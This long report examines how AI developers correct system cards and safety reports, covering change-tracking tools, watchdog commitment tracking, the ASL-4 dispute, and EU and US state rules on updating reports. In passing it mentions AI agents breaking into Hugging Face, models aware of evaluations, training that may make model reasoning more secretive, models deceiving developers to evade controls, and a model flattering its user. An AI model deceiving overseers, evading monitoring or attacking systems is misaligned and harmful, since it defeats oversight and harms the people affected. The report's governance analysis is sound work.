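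ConductAtlas, the tracker that logged 251 modified sentences in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, mainly serves lawyers and compliance staff. It monitors 838 documents from more than 360 organisations, mostly terms of service, privacy policies and similar texts, but also some system cards.

According to ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified*, its software fetches every document daily and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. When the hash changes, the software compares the old and new texts sentence by sentence and is supposed to ignore differences unrelated to the policy. ConductAtlas saves each new version with the time of capture and uses Anthropic's Claude models to help rate how serious the changes are.

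A matching fingerprint is very strong evidence that nobody edited the file between two captures. If the fingerprints differ, something on the page is different, but it may have nothing to do with the card.

### The Hugging Face link

On 7 September 2026, the tracker ConductAtlas logged that OpenAI had removed a link to its post about the Hugging Face incident from the GPT-5 card (*OpenAI GPT-5 System Card*, 2026). A second ConductAtlas record, *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), reports the same removal from the GPT-5.5 card. ConductAtlas rated both changes "low" in severity and thought the first looked like editorial reorganisation. It did not suggest that OpenAI was trying to hide the incident.

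The before-and-after text that ConductAtlas (2026) published for the GPT-5 page shows that the link had been in a "Keep reading" list at the bottom:

| Place in the list | 5 September | 7 September |
|---|---|---|
| First | Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | An Alien Mind (6 September) |
| Second | Path to Astra (1 September) | Research acceleration (6 September) |
| Third | The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead (26 August) | Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |

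The list apparently shows OpenAI's three latest posts on safety and related subjects. OpenAI published two new posts on 6 September, which pushed out the two oldest. ConductAtlas recorded that the same link disappeared from a third OpenAI page that day, which is consistent with all three pages using a shared list.

The link to "Path to Astra" disappeared too, but the software counted only the Hugging Face link as a removed sentence. The cause seems to be a stray error message, "Your browser does not support the video tag." It came just before the Hugging Face link and contained the only full stop in the list, so the software treated everything after it as a separate sentence. ConductAtlas also wrote that OpenAI had replaced the link with three others, but one of them was already there. It correctly counted two new links in its record for the GPT-5.5 card.

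### How ConductAtlas corrected itself

On 7 October, ConductAtlas updated its program for extracting text from web pages and ran it on old captures. The next day it replaced a 4 September record about the GPT-5.5 card with a notice, ConductAtlas' *This record has been withdrawn* (2026). The two captures behind the record contained the same text once the program ignored "page furniture", such as navigation and lists of related articles. ConductAtlas described the supposed change as an artefact "of how we read the page". This report earlier described that change, to the card's links, as too minor to need a note from OpenAI, but OpenAI had not edited the card's text at all.

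ConductAtlas withdrew a second record about the same card, dated 5 September, which concerned a Hugging Face link. It also withdrew a record about the GPT-5 card dated 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its Hugging Face post. That record may only reflect the post being added to the list. Both records of 7 September were still in place on 8 September, a month before the clean-up. They describe the same kind of difference, so they are not evidence of an edit either, whether or not ConductAtlas has since withdrawn them.

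These are retractions by the definitions used for developers, and they are good ones. Each is dated, explains the cause, makes clear that OpenAI was not at fault and links to a numbered entry in a public log. But they took five to six weeks, and the notices no longer show ConductAtlas's original claims, which its policy is to preserve in the log. Two entries are numbered 1101 and 1103, so if the numbering starts at one, the log contains more than a thousand corrections.

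False alarms can outnumber real edits on a page like this. If OpenAI edits a card twice a year and the page's list of recent posts changes twice a week, a tracker that treats the list as part of the card will raise about 104 false alarms a year and two true ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts will be real. The new program avoids this problem by ignoring the list, but it also ignores link labels, so it could miss a correction that a developer announces by adding a link to an addendum.

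Website redesigns cause similar confusion. On 5 September, ConductAtlas logged the removal of several system cards and technical reports from OpenAI's Safety Standards page and the addition of a "Load more" button. The missing links most likely still appeared when a visitor clicked the button.

### What a comparison can miss

ConductAtlas counted only 14 sentences on the GPT-5 page before the September change, which means it was comparing OpenAI's short web page for the card, not the full card. It would have missed a new number in one of the card's tables. A daily check can also miss a sentence that a developer publishes and deletes within hours, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Anthropic issues revised cards as new files and leaves the old ones unchanged, so a tracker has to follow the page that links to the latest file.

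ConductAtlas detected an update to the Sonnet 5 card on 14 July, four days after the date Anthropic gave in its changelog. Either Anthropic posted the file after 10 July or the tracker was slow. The entry concerned a recipe for reproducing a BrowseComp result, so the delay mattered little.

ConductAtlas bases its severity ratings on effects on users, such as the rights they give up and whether they can opt out. A developer could withdraw the main evidence for a safety claim without affecting users in these ways, so anyone who filters out changes rated "low" could miss important corrections.

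ConductAtlas is funded by subscriptions and accepts no payment from the companies it tracks. It does pay one of them, Anthropic, for a model that helps rate changes to companies' documents, including Anthropic's own. This gives ConductAtlas no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, and readers can check a rating against the published comparison. The Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen is a non-commercial alternative for some documents. It collects the policies of major platforms and generative AI services for long-term research.

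An archive of documents can't reveal a change that a developer made only to its product. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked several systems' refusals on more than 400 social issues over time. Its program, AI Watchman, covered OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the last in both English and Chinese. The paper found that the program could detect unannounced changes in company policy. The study was about content moderation rather than dangerous abilities, but repeating a fixed set of prompts could also show whether a refusal rate in an old system card still holds.

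### Checking promises

Watchdogs that follow safety policies mostly report changed or broken promises, and it would be a mistake to count these as corrections of evidence. A promise is about what a company will do, and the company can change it for good reasons without having said anything false. A safety claim is about what is true of a model. If a test result is wrong, no board decision can make it right, so the company has to correct it.

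At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments they would adopt policies for testing their most advanced models against "red line" risks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in its February 2025 tracker that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

The group also runs Watchtower, a dashboard of changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's article for the group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases. In one, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance".

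The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

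The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer applied an old safety result to a model that result did not cover. The questions prompted a new claim from Google, but without published results, outsiders cannot check it.

xAI's policy barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing the policy, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher answers that loss of control is, if anything, a bigger risk when a model acts as an agent. She also reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking was just under the limit, with an "honesty rate of 49%". That figure must be the rate of lying, since a low honesty rate would count against the model.

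OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a rule in its safety framework meant. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity, which under the framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI conceded on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

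The Midas Project looks for violations and argues for stricter rules, so readers cannot tell from its list how often companies keep their promises. Its cases are still useful because most are based on documents and dates that anyone can check.

### METR's comparisons

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, checking each for nine elements. All twelve companies describe how they will update their policies, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. None of the nine elements is a commitment to correct a published result that turns out to be wrong.

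METR published this edition in December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic, one of the eight, dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. The summary still refers to "all three policies", apparently a phrase left over from an earlier edition. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, useful for quick checks, lists the published policies with the dates of their last updates and names the companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a policy.

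METR often depends on developers for access. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, it fine-tuned the model to see whether a malicious user could push it past a danger threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the method and gave 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI set the scope of the review, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account for OpenAI's approval. METR disclosed these terms at the top of that account. The terms make the absence of a criticism less reassuring, though they don't make METR's published criticisms less credible.

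### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

The best-documented dispute over a changed promise concerns AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), one level above the protections Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. In its first scaling policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The company would then know how to recognize the next level of danger before its models came close to it.

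Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, noted that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4, even though Anthropic had announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024, Anthropic had redefined its safety levels as sets of safeguards and dropped its requirement to define the next level in advance.

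The spokesperson also pointed to the old versions on Anthropic's website, which come with descriptions of the major changes. Anthropic did not mention the dropped promise in its main version history, but it discussed the change in a redline (a copy of the policy with additions and deletions marked) linked from the same page. Lovely added this to his article after publication and noted the update at the top.

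Anthropic then objected that its policy did define ASL-4's capability thresholds. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is approaching a threshold, and that the current policy lacked these. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article suggested that Anthropic had perhaps not yet "reached" ASL-3, because it had adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that Opus 4 needed them. This defence may show that Anthropic kept the literal promise, but it does little to show that Anthropic met the promise's purpose, which was to have the next level ready in time.

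Lovely was right that the promise had changed, and about half right that it had changed "quietly". A redline records every edit, so it is more complete than a summary, but few people will open one unless they already suspect a change. The exchange led Lovely to correct his article, though he kept "quietly" in the headline, and led Anthropic to explain itself to him. He does not report any change to Anthropic's version history.

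The dispute was about a promise and did not show that any of Anthropic's test results for Opus 4 were wrong. It did affect one factual claim, because Anthropic had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4 protections, and that conclusion depended on how the ASL-4 thresholds were defined. The missing warning-sign tests mattered little to the conclusion if the thresholds were clear, but if the thresholds were vague, it is hard to know what Anthropic had ruled out.

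Safety commitments can also bias how developers judge the evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding otherwise could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, his account is a reason to look closely at any claim that a model fell just short of a threshold, as with the 1.26-problem margin on SWE-bench Verified.

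### Close reading

Software that compares versions of a document cannot find a claim that was unsupported from the start, because the text never changes. OpenAI once wrote on its website that it would not release a model that crossed a "medium" risk threshold without sufficient safeguards, but its framework applied that condition to the "high" threshold. The mistake was obvious to anyone who knew the framework, but a tracker would not have flagged it.

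AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the leading companies' safety practices, has criticised developers for drawing conclusions that their evaluation reports do not support. A developer may accurately report that a model scored high on a biology test, then conclude that the model is not dangerous without explaining how it could be safe despite that score.

AI Lab Watch applied similar scrutiny to OpenAI's framework when the company revised it in April 2025. OpenAI said it was revising the framework partly because its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe, but it was now "on the cusp of systems that can do new science", and stronger models would need more planning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" but "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. One objection was that OpenAI did not specify how sure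 it had to be that a safeguard worked. Without such a standard, later evidence can make a safeguard look weaker but cannot show that OpenAI has broken its policy.

Other readers found changes that were easy to miss. Adler noticed that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though Fortune (2025) reports that he was happy overall to see the framework updated. OpenAI had included an appendix that looked like a list of changes, but Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on it because "it is incomplete". Such a list can be worse than none because readers who trust it have no reason to compare the two versions.

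Mowshowitz reviews most major system cards, often within days. In the 244-page card for Claude Opus 4.8, he found that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model used to cross it by giving significant help to people trying to make such weapons, but now it has to be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts. A model that saved a weapons team months of work but could not replace its best virologist might cross the old threshold and not the new one.

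Anthropic called the threshold change a "revision" in the policy and a "clarification" in the card. Mowshowitz is right that "revision" is the better word. Being below the new threshold is less reassuring than being below the old one, so readers who compare cards need to know that the threshold moved. He believed Opus 4.8 did not fall between the two thresholds, in which case the change did not affect the verdict on that model.

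He also worried about a form of double counting. A developer might withhold a powerful model because it is dangerous, then argue that a slightly weaker one needs no extra precautions because the powerful one already exists. He did not think Anthropic had done this with Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, but he thought the pattern was worth watching.

This kind of review depends on one person's attention. Mowshowitz follows Anthropic closely, but he did not notice the policy update until he read about it in the card. An automated alert would have helped him. He also reported that Opus 4.8 agreed with his criticism of the new threshold, but this is weak support because models tend to agree with their users.

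Samadi worked more slowly and systematically. He examined three OpenAI cards, two Anthropic cards, two Google DeepMind documents on Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. For each, he asked whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to a threshold, then to the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. He did not rank the models or try to verify their scores.

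Meta did well on this test in one respect. It reported that Muse Spark had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and argued separately that the safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. If someone later defeats a safeguard, readers will know which part of the argument has failed. Meta also included a changelog. Samadi cautioned that so much detail can make readers confident before they have understood the report's limits.

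His method is suited to judging whether a claim was well supported on the day of release. It cannot show how a developer responds to later evidence, because he mostly read one version of each document. Eight documents from four companies are also too few to show how the industry behaves.

Outside reviewers have the most influence when they see a document before publication. OpenAI, for example, answered Redwood Research's main questions by revising its draft on graded reasoning. By the time a card is public, the developer has already released the model and has less reason to reconsider its argument.

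### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for action against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mainly on public documents, research and news reports, and used a survey of the companies to fill gaps.

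Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". This finding is about commitments to pause, and a developer could keep all of them and still leave a discredited test result in its system card.

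Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and all but Alibaba received failing grades. Their practices may be worse, but reviewers also have less to credit when a company discloses little. Mistral complained that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. Axios notes that several reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI. They may grade more strictly as a result, but that would not explain why they placed one company above another.

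FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He cited the rise in participation from almost none of them at first to more than half. This shows that companies care about the index, but he gave no example of one correcting a document because of it.

Axios mentions no indicator for corrections, but confirming that the index has none would require checking all 37. If FLI added one and all indicators counted equally, it would make up less than 3% of the total, so a company could ignore it with little effect on its grade.

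Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has come closer to measuring corrections. For the first edition, in 2023, its researchers scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, including whether each published a changelog for its model. A developer could earn that point by listing new features, even if it left an outdated safety result in place.

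## Duties to update a safety report in law and company policy

The European Union and three US states now have laws on the safety documents that developers of the most advanced models must write, and breaking these laws can bring a fine. Many developers also have their own policies. Most of these laws and policies cover what a developer must report when it releases a model, and few directly address what it must do if it later learns that a report was wrong.

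The error that Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026 is a good test of these rules. It exposed the reasoning text of Claude Mythos Preview to training rewards in about 8% of episodes, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. The questions are whether each rule would have required Anthropic to revise its report on the two released models, by what date, and whether the public would have seen the revision. Deadlines counted from 7 April are the latest possible, because Anthropic must have known about the error by then.

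### When the EU Code requires an update

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm) of their most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to do this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

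A company that signs must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market, and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. In the report, the company must justify accepting the model's risks and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The company must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

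- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, or soon will.
- The way people use the model, or build it into other systems, has changed materially or soon will.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New developments materially weaken the link between test results and behaviour outside the test, materially improve testing methods, or suggest for some other reason that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

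The last example covers much of what went wrong with tests in late 2025 and 2026. For instance, evaluation awareness weakens the link between a test and real behaviour. The broken problems in SWE-bench Verified are a different fault, because they made the score wrong even as a measure of performance on the test's own tasks. They could still show that an assessment was materially inaccurate.

The 8% error is a borderline case for an update. In favour of one, the larger error made the Opus 4.6 card's figure of under 0.01% of episodes a poor guide to total exposure, and the Code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of information the AI Office needs to judge whether safeguards work. But Anthropic's case for safety relied little on reasoning text, and the company still rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low after finding the error. Anthropic could reasonably have decided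 that the error weakened its evidence without materially undermining its justification.

The list of conditions could settle in advance whether an error requires an update. If Anthropic had written that its justification would fail once rewards reached the model's reasoning in more than, say, 1% of episodes, an error above that level would clearly require one. But a company chooses its own conditions, and vague ones leave it more room to argue later.

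The Code also requires a company to base the updated report on a full risk assessment, which normally includes tests by independent outsiders, so correcting one figure is not enough. This is sensible after a serious discovery, but it makes an update expensive, which gives a company that has found a modest error a reason to conclude that the error is not material.

### The EU deadlines

The Code's deadlines are precise for incidents and loose for undercut evidence.

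| What happens | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It learns of grounds for an update | Complete the updated Model Report | "A reasonable amount of time" |
| It approves the update internally | Give the AI Office access | 5 business days |
| It plans a deliberate change to the model that triggers an update | Complete the update | Before releasing the changed model |
| Six months pass for one of its most capable models | Send an updated report, with exceptions | Every 6 months |
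| Its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | Send a first incident report | 5 days after learning of the involvement |
| Its model is involved in a death | Send a first incident report | 10 days after learning of the involvement |

If Anthropic had approved an update on 7 April, it would have had to give the AI Office access by 14 April. But the five days run from approval, and the only limit on how long a company takes to investigate, write and approve the update is the word "reasonable". Two weeks would probably be reasonable for an error of this kind and a year would not, but the Code leaves everything in between open to argument.

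The six-monthly update requirement might not have applied either. A company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report. Anthropic could argue that it qualified for this exception, because discovering an old training error did not change Opus 4.6 itself. The requirement also covers only a company's most capable models on the market, and Opus 4.6 may no longer have been one of them by August.

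The incident deadlines would not have applied, because nobody had traced any harm to the error. They would matter more for the summer's break-ins, because an AI agent's attack on a company like Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. Such a breach requires a first report within five days, further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Other companies might also have to review their Model Reports, because under the Code, incidents with "similar" models can be grounds for an update.

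### What the public sees in Europe

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. An updated report must have a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the company changed it. A marked correction has the same features, but the company must provide these to the AI Office rather than to the public.

The public gets much less information. Under the Code, a company must publish a summary of the report and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive material. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not expressly require it to include the changelog. A company need not publish a summary if its model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model under the Code's criteria.

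An earlier draft of the Code required more public transparency. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, lists "Reduced public transparency requirements" in its changelog among the changes METR made to match the final text.

Anthropic could therefore have reported the 8% error in full to the AI Office while publishing a summary that omitted it, or no new summary at all. Its voluntary disclosure in April was more informative than anything the Code would certainly have required it to publish. Secrecy has some justification, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. That argument is weaker for a single percentage describing a training error, because an attacker could do little with it.

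The Commission could not yet enforce these duties in April. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, so it could now ask whether and when Anthropic updated its reports on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that enforcement begins a year later for models already on the market. The Commission therefore cannot enforce the duties for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, until August 2027, even though that model's reasoning was also exposed to training rewards.

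Companies that have not signed the Code still have these obligations. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which the Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life. Non-signatories have more freedom over the form of the assessment, and it is less clear when an update would count as late.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large frontier developers, which New York defines as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which New York defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

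| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| When a safety report is due | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Express duty to correct an earlier report | None | None | None in the bill's published summary |
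| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Reporting required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties |

In all three states a system card can serve as the safety report, which the laws call a transparency report. Developers must publish one when they release a model, but they don't have to publish another when they discover a mistake. Under California's law, the only one in force in April 2026, Anthropic would not have had to revise its reports on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It would have had to publish a new report if it had retrained either model enough to count as "substantially modified". California lets each developer describe in its own safety framework how it decides this.

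The laws thus encourage developers to disclose errors in later cards. A developer that learns of an error in May and releases its next model in July can disclose the error in the new card, as Anthropic did in its April document on Mythos Preview, and leave the older card unchanged.

### Framework changes and false statements

California is stricter about changes to a developer's framework, the published document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". Still, the public can expect to learn within a month if a company weakens a promise in its framework, but has no similar assurance of learning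 that a test result was wrong.

The best legal argument for correcting an old report comes from California's separate ban on developers making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban exempts any statement that "was made in good faith" and was reasonable in the situation. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

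Applied to the Opus 4.6 card, the ban raises three questions:

- **Was the statement misleading?** The figure of under 0.01% may be accurate for the smaller error, but not as the total.
- **Was it reasonable?** Nothing suggests bad faith. But Redwood Research estimated that one person could have found the larger error in a few hours, and a regulator could argue that a reasonable company would have checked before publishing so small a figure.
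- **Does a developer go on "making" a statement by leaving it online?** The exception is worded in the past tense, which suggests that only the circumstances at the time of publication matter. On that reading, an honest mistake stays protected after the developer learns the truth. If keeping a statement on a website counts as making it anew, the protection would have ended by 7 April.

The law does not settle the last question, which matters most for old system cards. It also arises with OpenAI's claim that its GPT-5.6 models could not attack hardened targets unaided, which was still in their system card five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A developer that repeats an outdated claim in a new document is in a weaker position, because the repetition is clearly a new statement.

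California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. On a three-month schedule, Anthropic would have had to send its next summary by early July. That summary might have mentioned the error if Anthropic's assessment of internal risks did, but the law does not require developers to publish these summaries.

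### What New York and Illinois add

The wording on transparency reports and false statements in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost identical to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act would not have required a revised report either if the error had come to light in April 2027 instead.

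New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents would not have changed this. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts as a critical safety incident only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A training error that might have taught a model to be more secretive does not meet that definition. Even for incidents that qualify, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but does not have to.

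The act's only explicit penalty for leaving false information uncorrected is $1,000 a day. It applies to a separate disclosure statement that large developers must file with the state, which includes the company's name, addresses, major owners and contacts. As the act stands, the daily penalty does not cover outdated test results.

New York could close this gap without a new law by requiring dated corrections to transparency reports. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency.

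Illinois relies more on auditors. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state AI law to require independent audits of developers' compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Lawyers differ on which other duties do not take effect until 2028. Wilson Sonsini lists the rules on frameworks, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed, lists transparency reports.

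The two law firms also describe the scope of the audits differently. According to DLA Piper (2026), an auditor checks compliance with the part of the law about frameworks. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* refers to "substantial compliance with the Act" and an assessment of internal controls. In the 8% case, an auditor who looked only at whether Anthropic had followed its framework might have nothing to report, whereas one who examined internal controls might ask why nobody had checked what the reward code could read.

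Neither kind of audit would necessarily lead to a corrected system card. Developers must publish some of the audit results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so the public might learn of a weak process. But audits are annual, so a reader could wait many months for one that covered a given error. Readers also cannot sue over the error themselves, because the law creates no private right of action.

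### A written update rule

California and New York require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York can fine those that don't. A company could therefore make a promise to correct its safety reports legally binding by putting it in the framework. This also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague or to put them in a separate voluntary policy, which the state laws less clearly cover.

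METR's example framework, written as if by an imaginary developer, contains a specific promise to revise a model report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The list of possible causes is similar to the EU Code's, but ends with "material changes in any of the inputs" to the developer's decision that the risk was acceptable.

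The imaginary developer also promises to:

- complete a "timely" update after learning of the change;
- bring the information in the previous report up to date, with references to the old report for sections that have not changed;
- add a version number and a changelog with the date of each change; and
- send the update to everyone who received the original, by the same means, within five business days of approving it.

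The last promise is the most useful for readers of an old system card. If Anthropic had published its original report on a web page, it would have had to publish the correction there too, subject to the same redactions. The public would then have seen a revised report on Opus 4.6 if the error was serious enough to require one.

That remains uncertain, because METR kept the Code's threshold. If Anthropic had based its decision partly on the model's reasoning, the exposure would count as a change to an input, but Anthropic could still have denied that the change materially undermined the justification. "Timely" is no more precise a deadline than "reasonable".

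Another part of the template would have caught the error more reliably. Every three months, the imaginary developer reports on the risks of using its models internally to the AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public. Suitable evidence includes whether the developer has "trained against reasoning traces" or done anything else that might make models harder to monitor. Anthropic would have had to address the subject by early July, whether or not it considered the error material, although it might have argued that accidental exposure differs from training against the reasoning.

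METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the laws, and that it does not represent METR's recommendations "absent regulatory requirements".

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Company policies cover when to release a model in more detail than when to revise a report. In the 15 April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework (dated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For models that reach Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

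OpenAI had a problem similar to the 8% case, since graders had been able to read the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and other models. Such an error could matter under the deployment rule if OpenAI relied on reading the model's reasoning as a safeguard. But it is unclear whether "deploy" covers keeping a released model available after a safeguard turns out to be weaker than expected. The framework also tracks three kinds of risk (biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and misalignment is not a category of its own. The deployment rule sets no deadline for revising a system card, and OpenAI published its findings in May 2026 without being forced to by the rule.

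Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September 2025, has separate capability levels for misalignment, so a similar error at Google would be more closely related to what the framework covers. But those levels describe what a model is able to do, while exposed reasoning mainly affects how far a developer can trust its evidence about what the model tends to do. An error could weaken that evidence without moving the model across any level. Like the other policies that METR compared, the framework has provisions for updating the policy itself, but updating a policy is different from correcting a report on a model already in use.

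Even without the April disclosure, the regular risk reports under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* would have given the public an account of the exposed reasoning. The next report after February 2026 was due by August, four months after the disclosure. Anthropic published it on 14 August with a fuller account.

The schedule has an advantage over the EU Code's trigger because Anthropic has to write the next report whether or not it thinks an error is material. The reports also cover older models, and the public can read them, though Anthropic can redact parts. But a new risk report does not amend an old system card, so someone who opened the Opus 4.6 card in September 2026 to see how far training had affected the model's reasoning could not assume that the reporting schedule had led Anthropic to correct the card.

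## What an adequate correction norm would require

Current laws and company policies rarely specify when or where AI developers should correct an old safety report. Scientific journals, listed companies and operators of hazardous equipment have dealt with similar problems for longer. Each field has a trigger for reopening a published conclusion, a form of notice and a remedy.

| Field | Trigger | Notice | Remedy |
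|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific journals | An editor becomes convinced that a paper is seriously flawed or misleading | A free public notice that gives the reasons | Correction or retraction |
| Companies listed in the US | The company decides, or its auditor advises, that nobody should rely on past accounts | A public filing within four business days | Corrected accounts |
| Safety cases for hazardous equipment | Someone finds a reason to doubt a step in the safety argument | Usually to the regulator or operator | A revised argument, or limits on use |

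### Journal retractions

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) writes voluntary guidelines for journals. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) ask for a notice that is clearly labelled as a retraction, free to read, and explicit about who is retracting the paper and why. COPE revised the guidelines in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, journals should now publish the notice "as soon as possible" once the editor is convinced that a retraction is warranted, without waiting for uncooperative authors or a university investigation.

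COPE set no deadline because the time needed to reach a decision varies so widely, its chair said. Andrew Grey, a researcher at the University of Auckland who has exposed many unreliable papers, called the wording "too vague" and thought a notice should follow the decision within a few weeks. His view is supported by the experience of Elisabeth Bik, who searches papers for manipulated images. She told Chemistry World that she had reported about 800 papers to journals in 2015, and that journals had retracted or corrected a third of them after five years and only half after nine.

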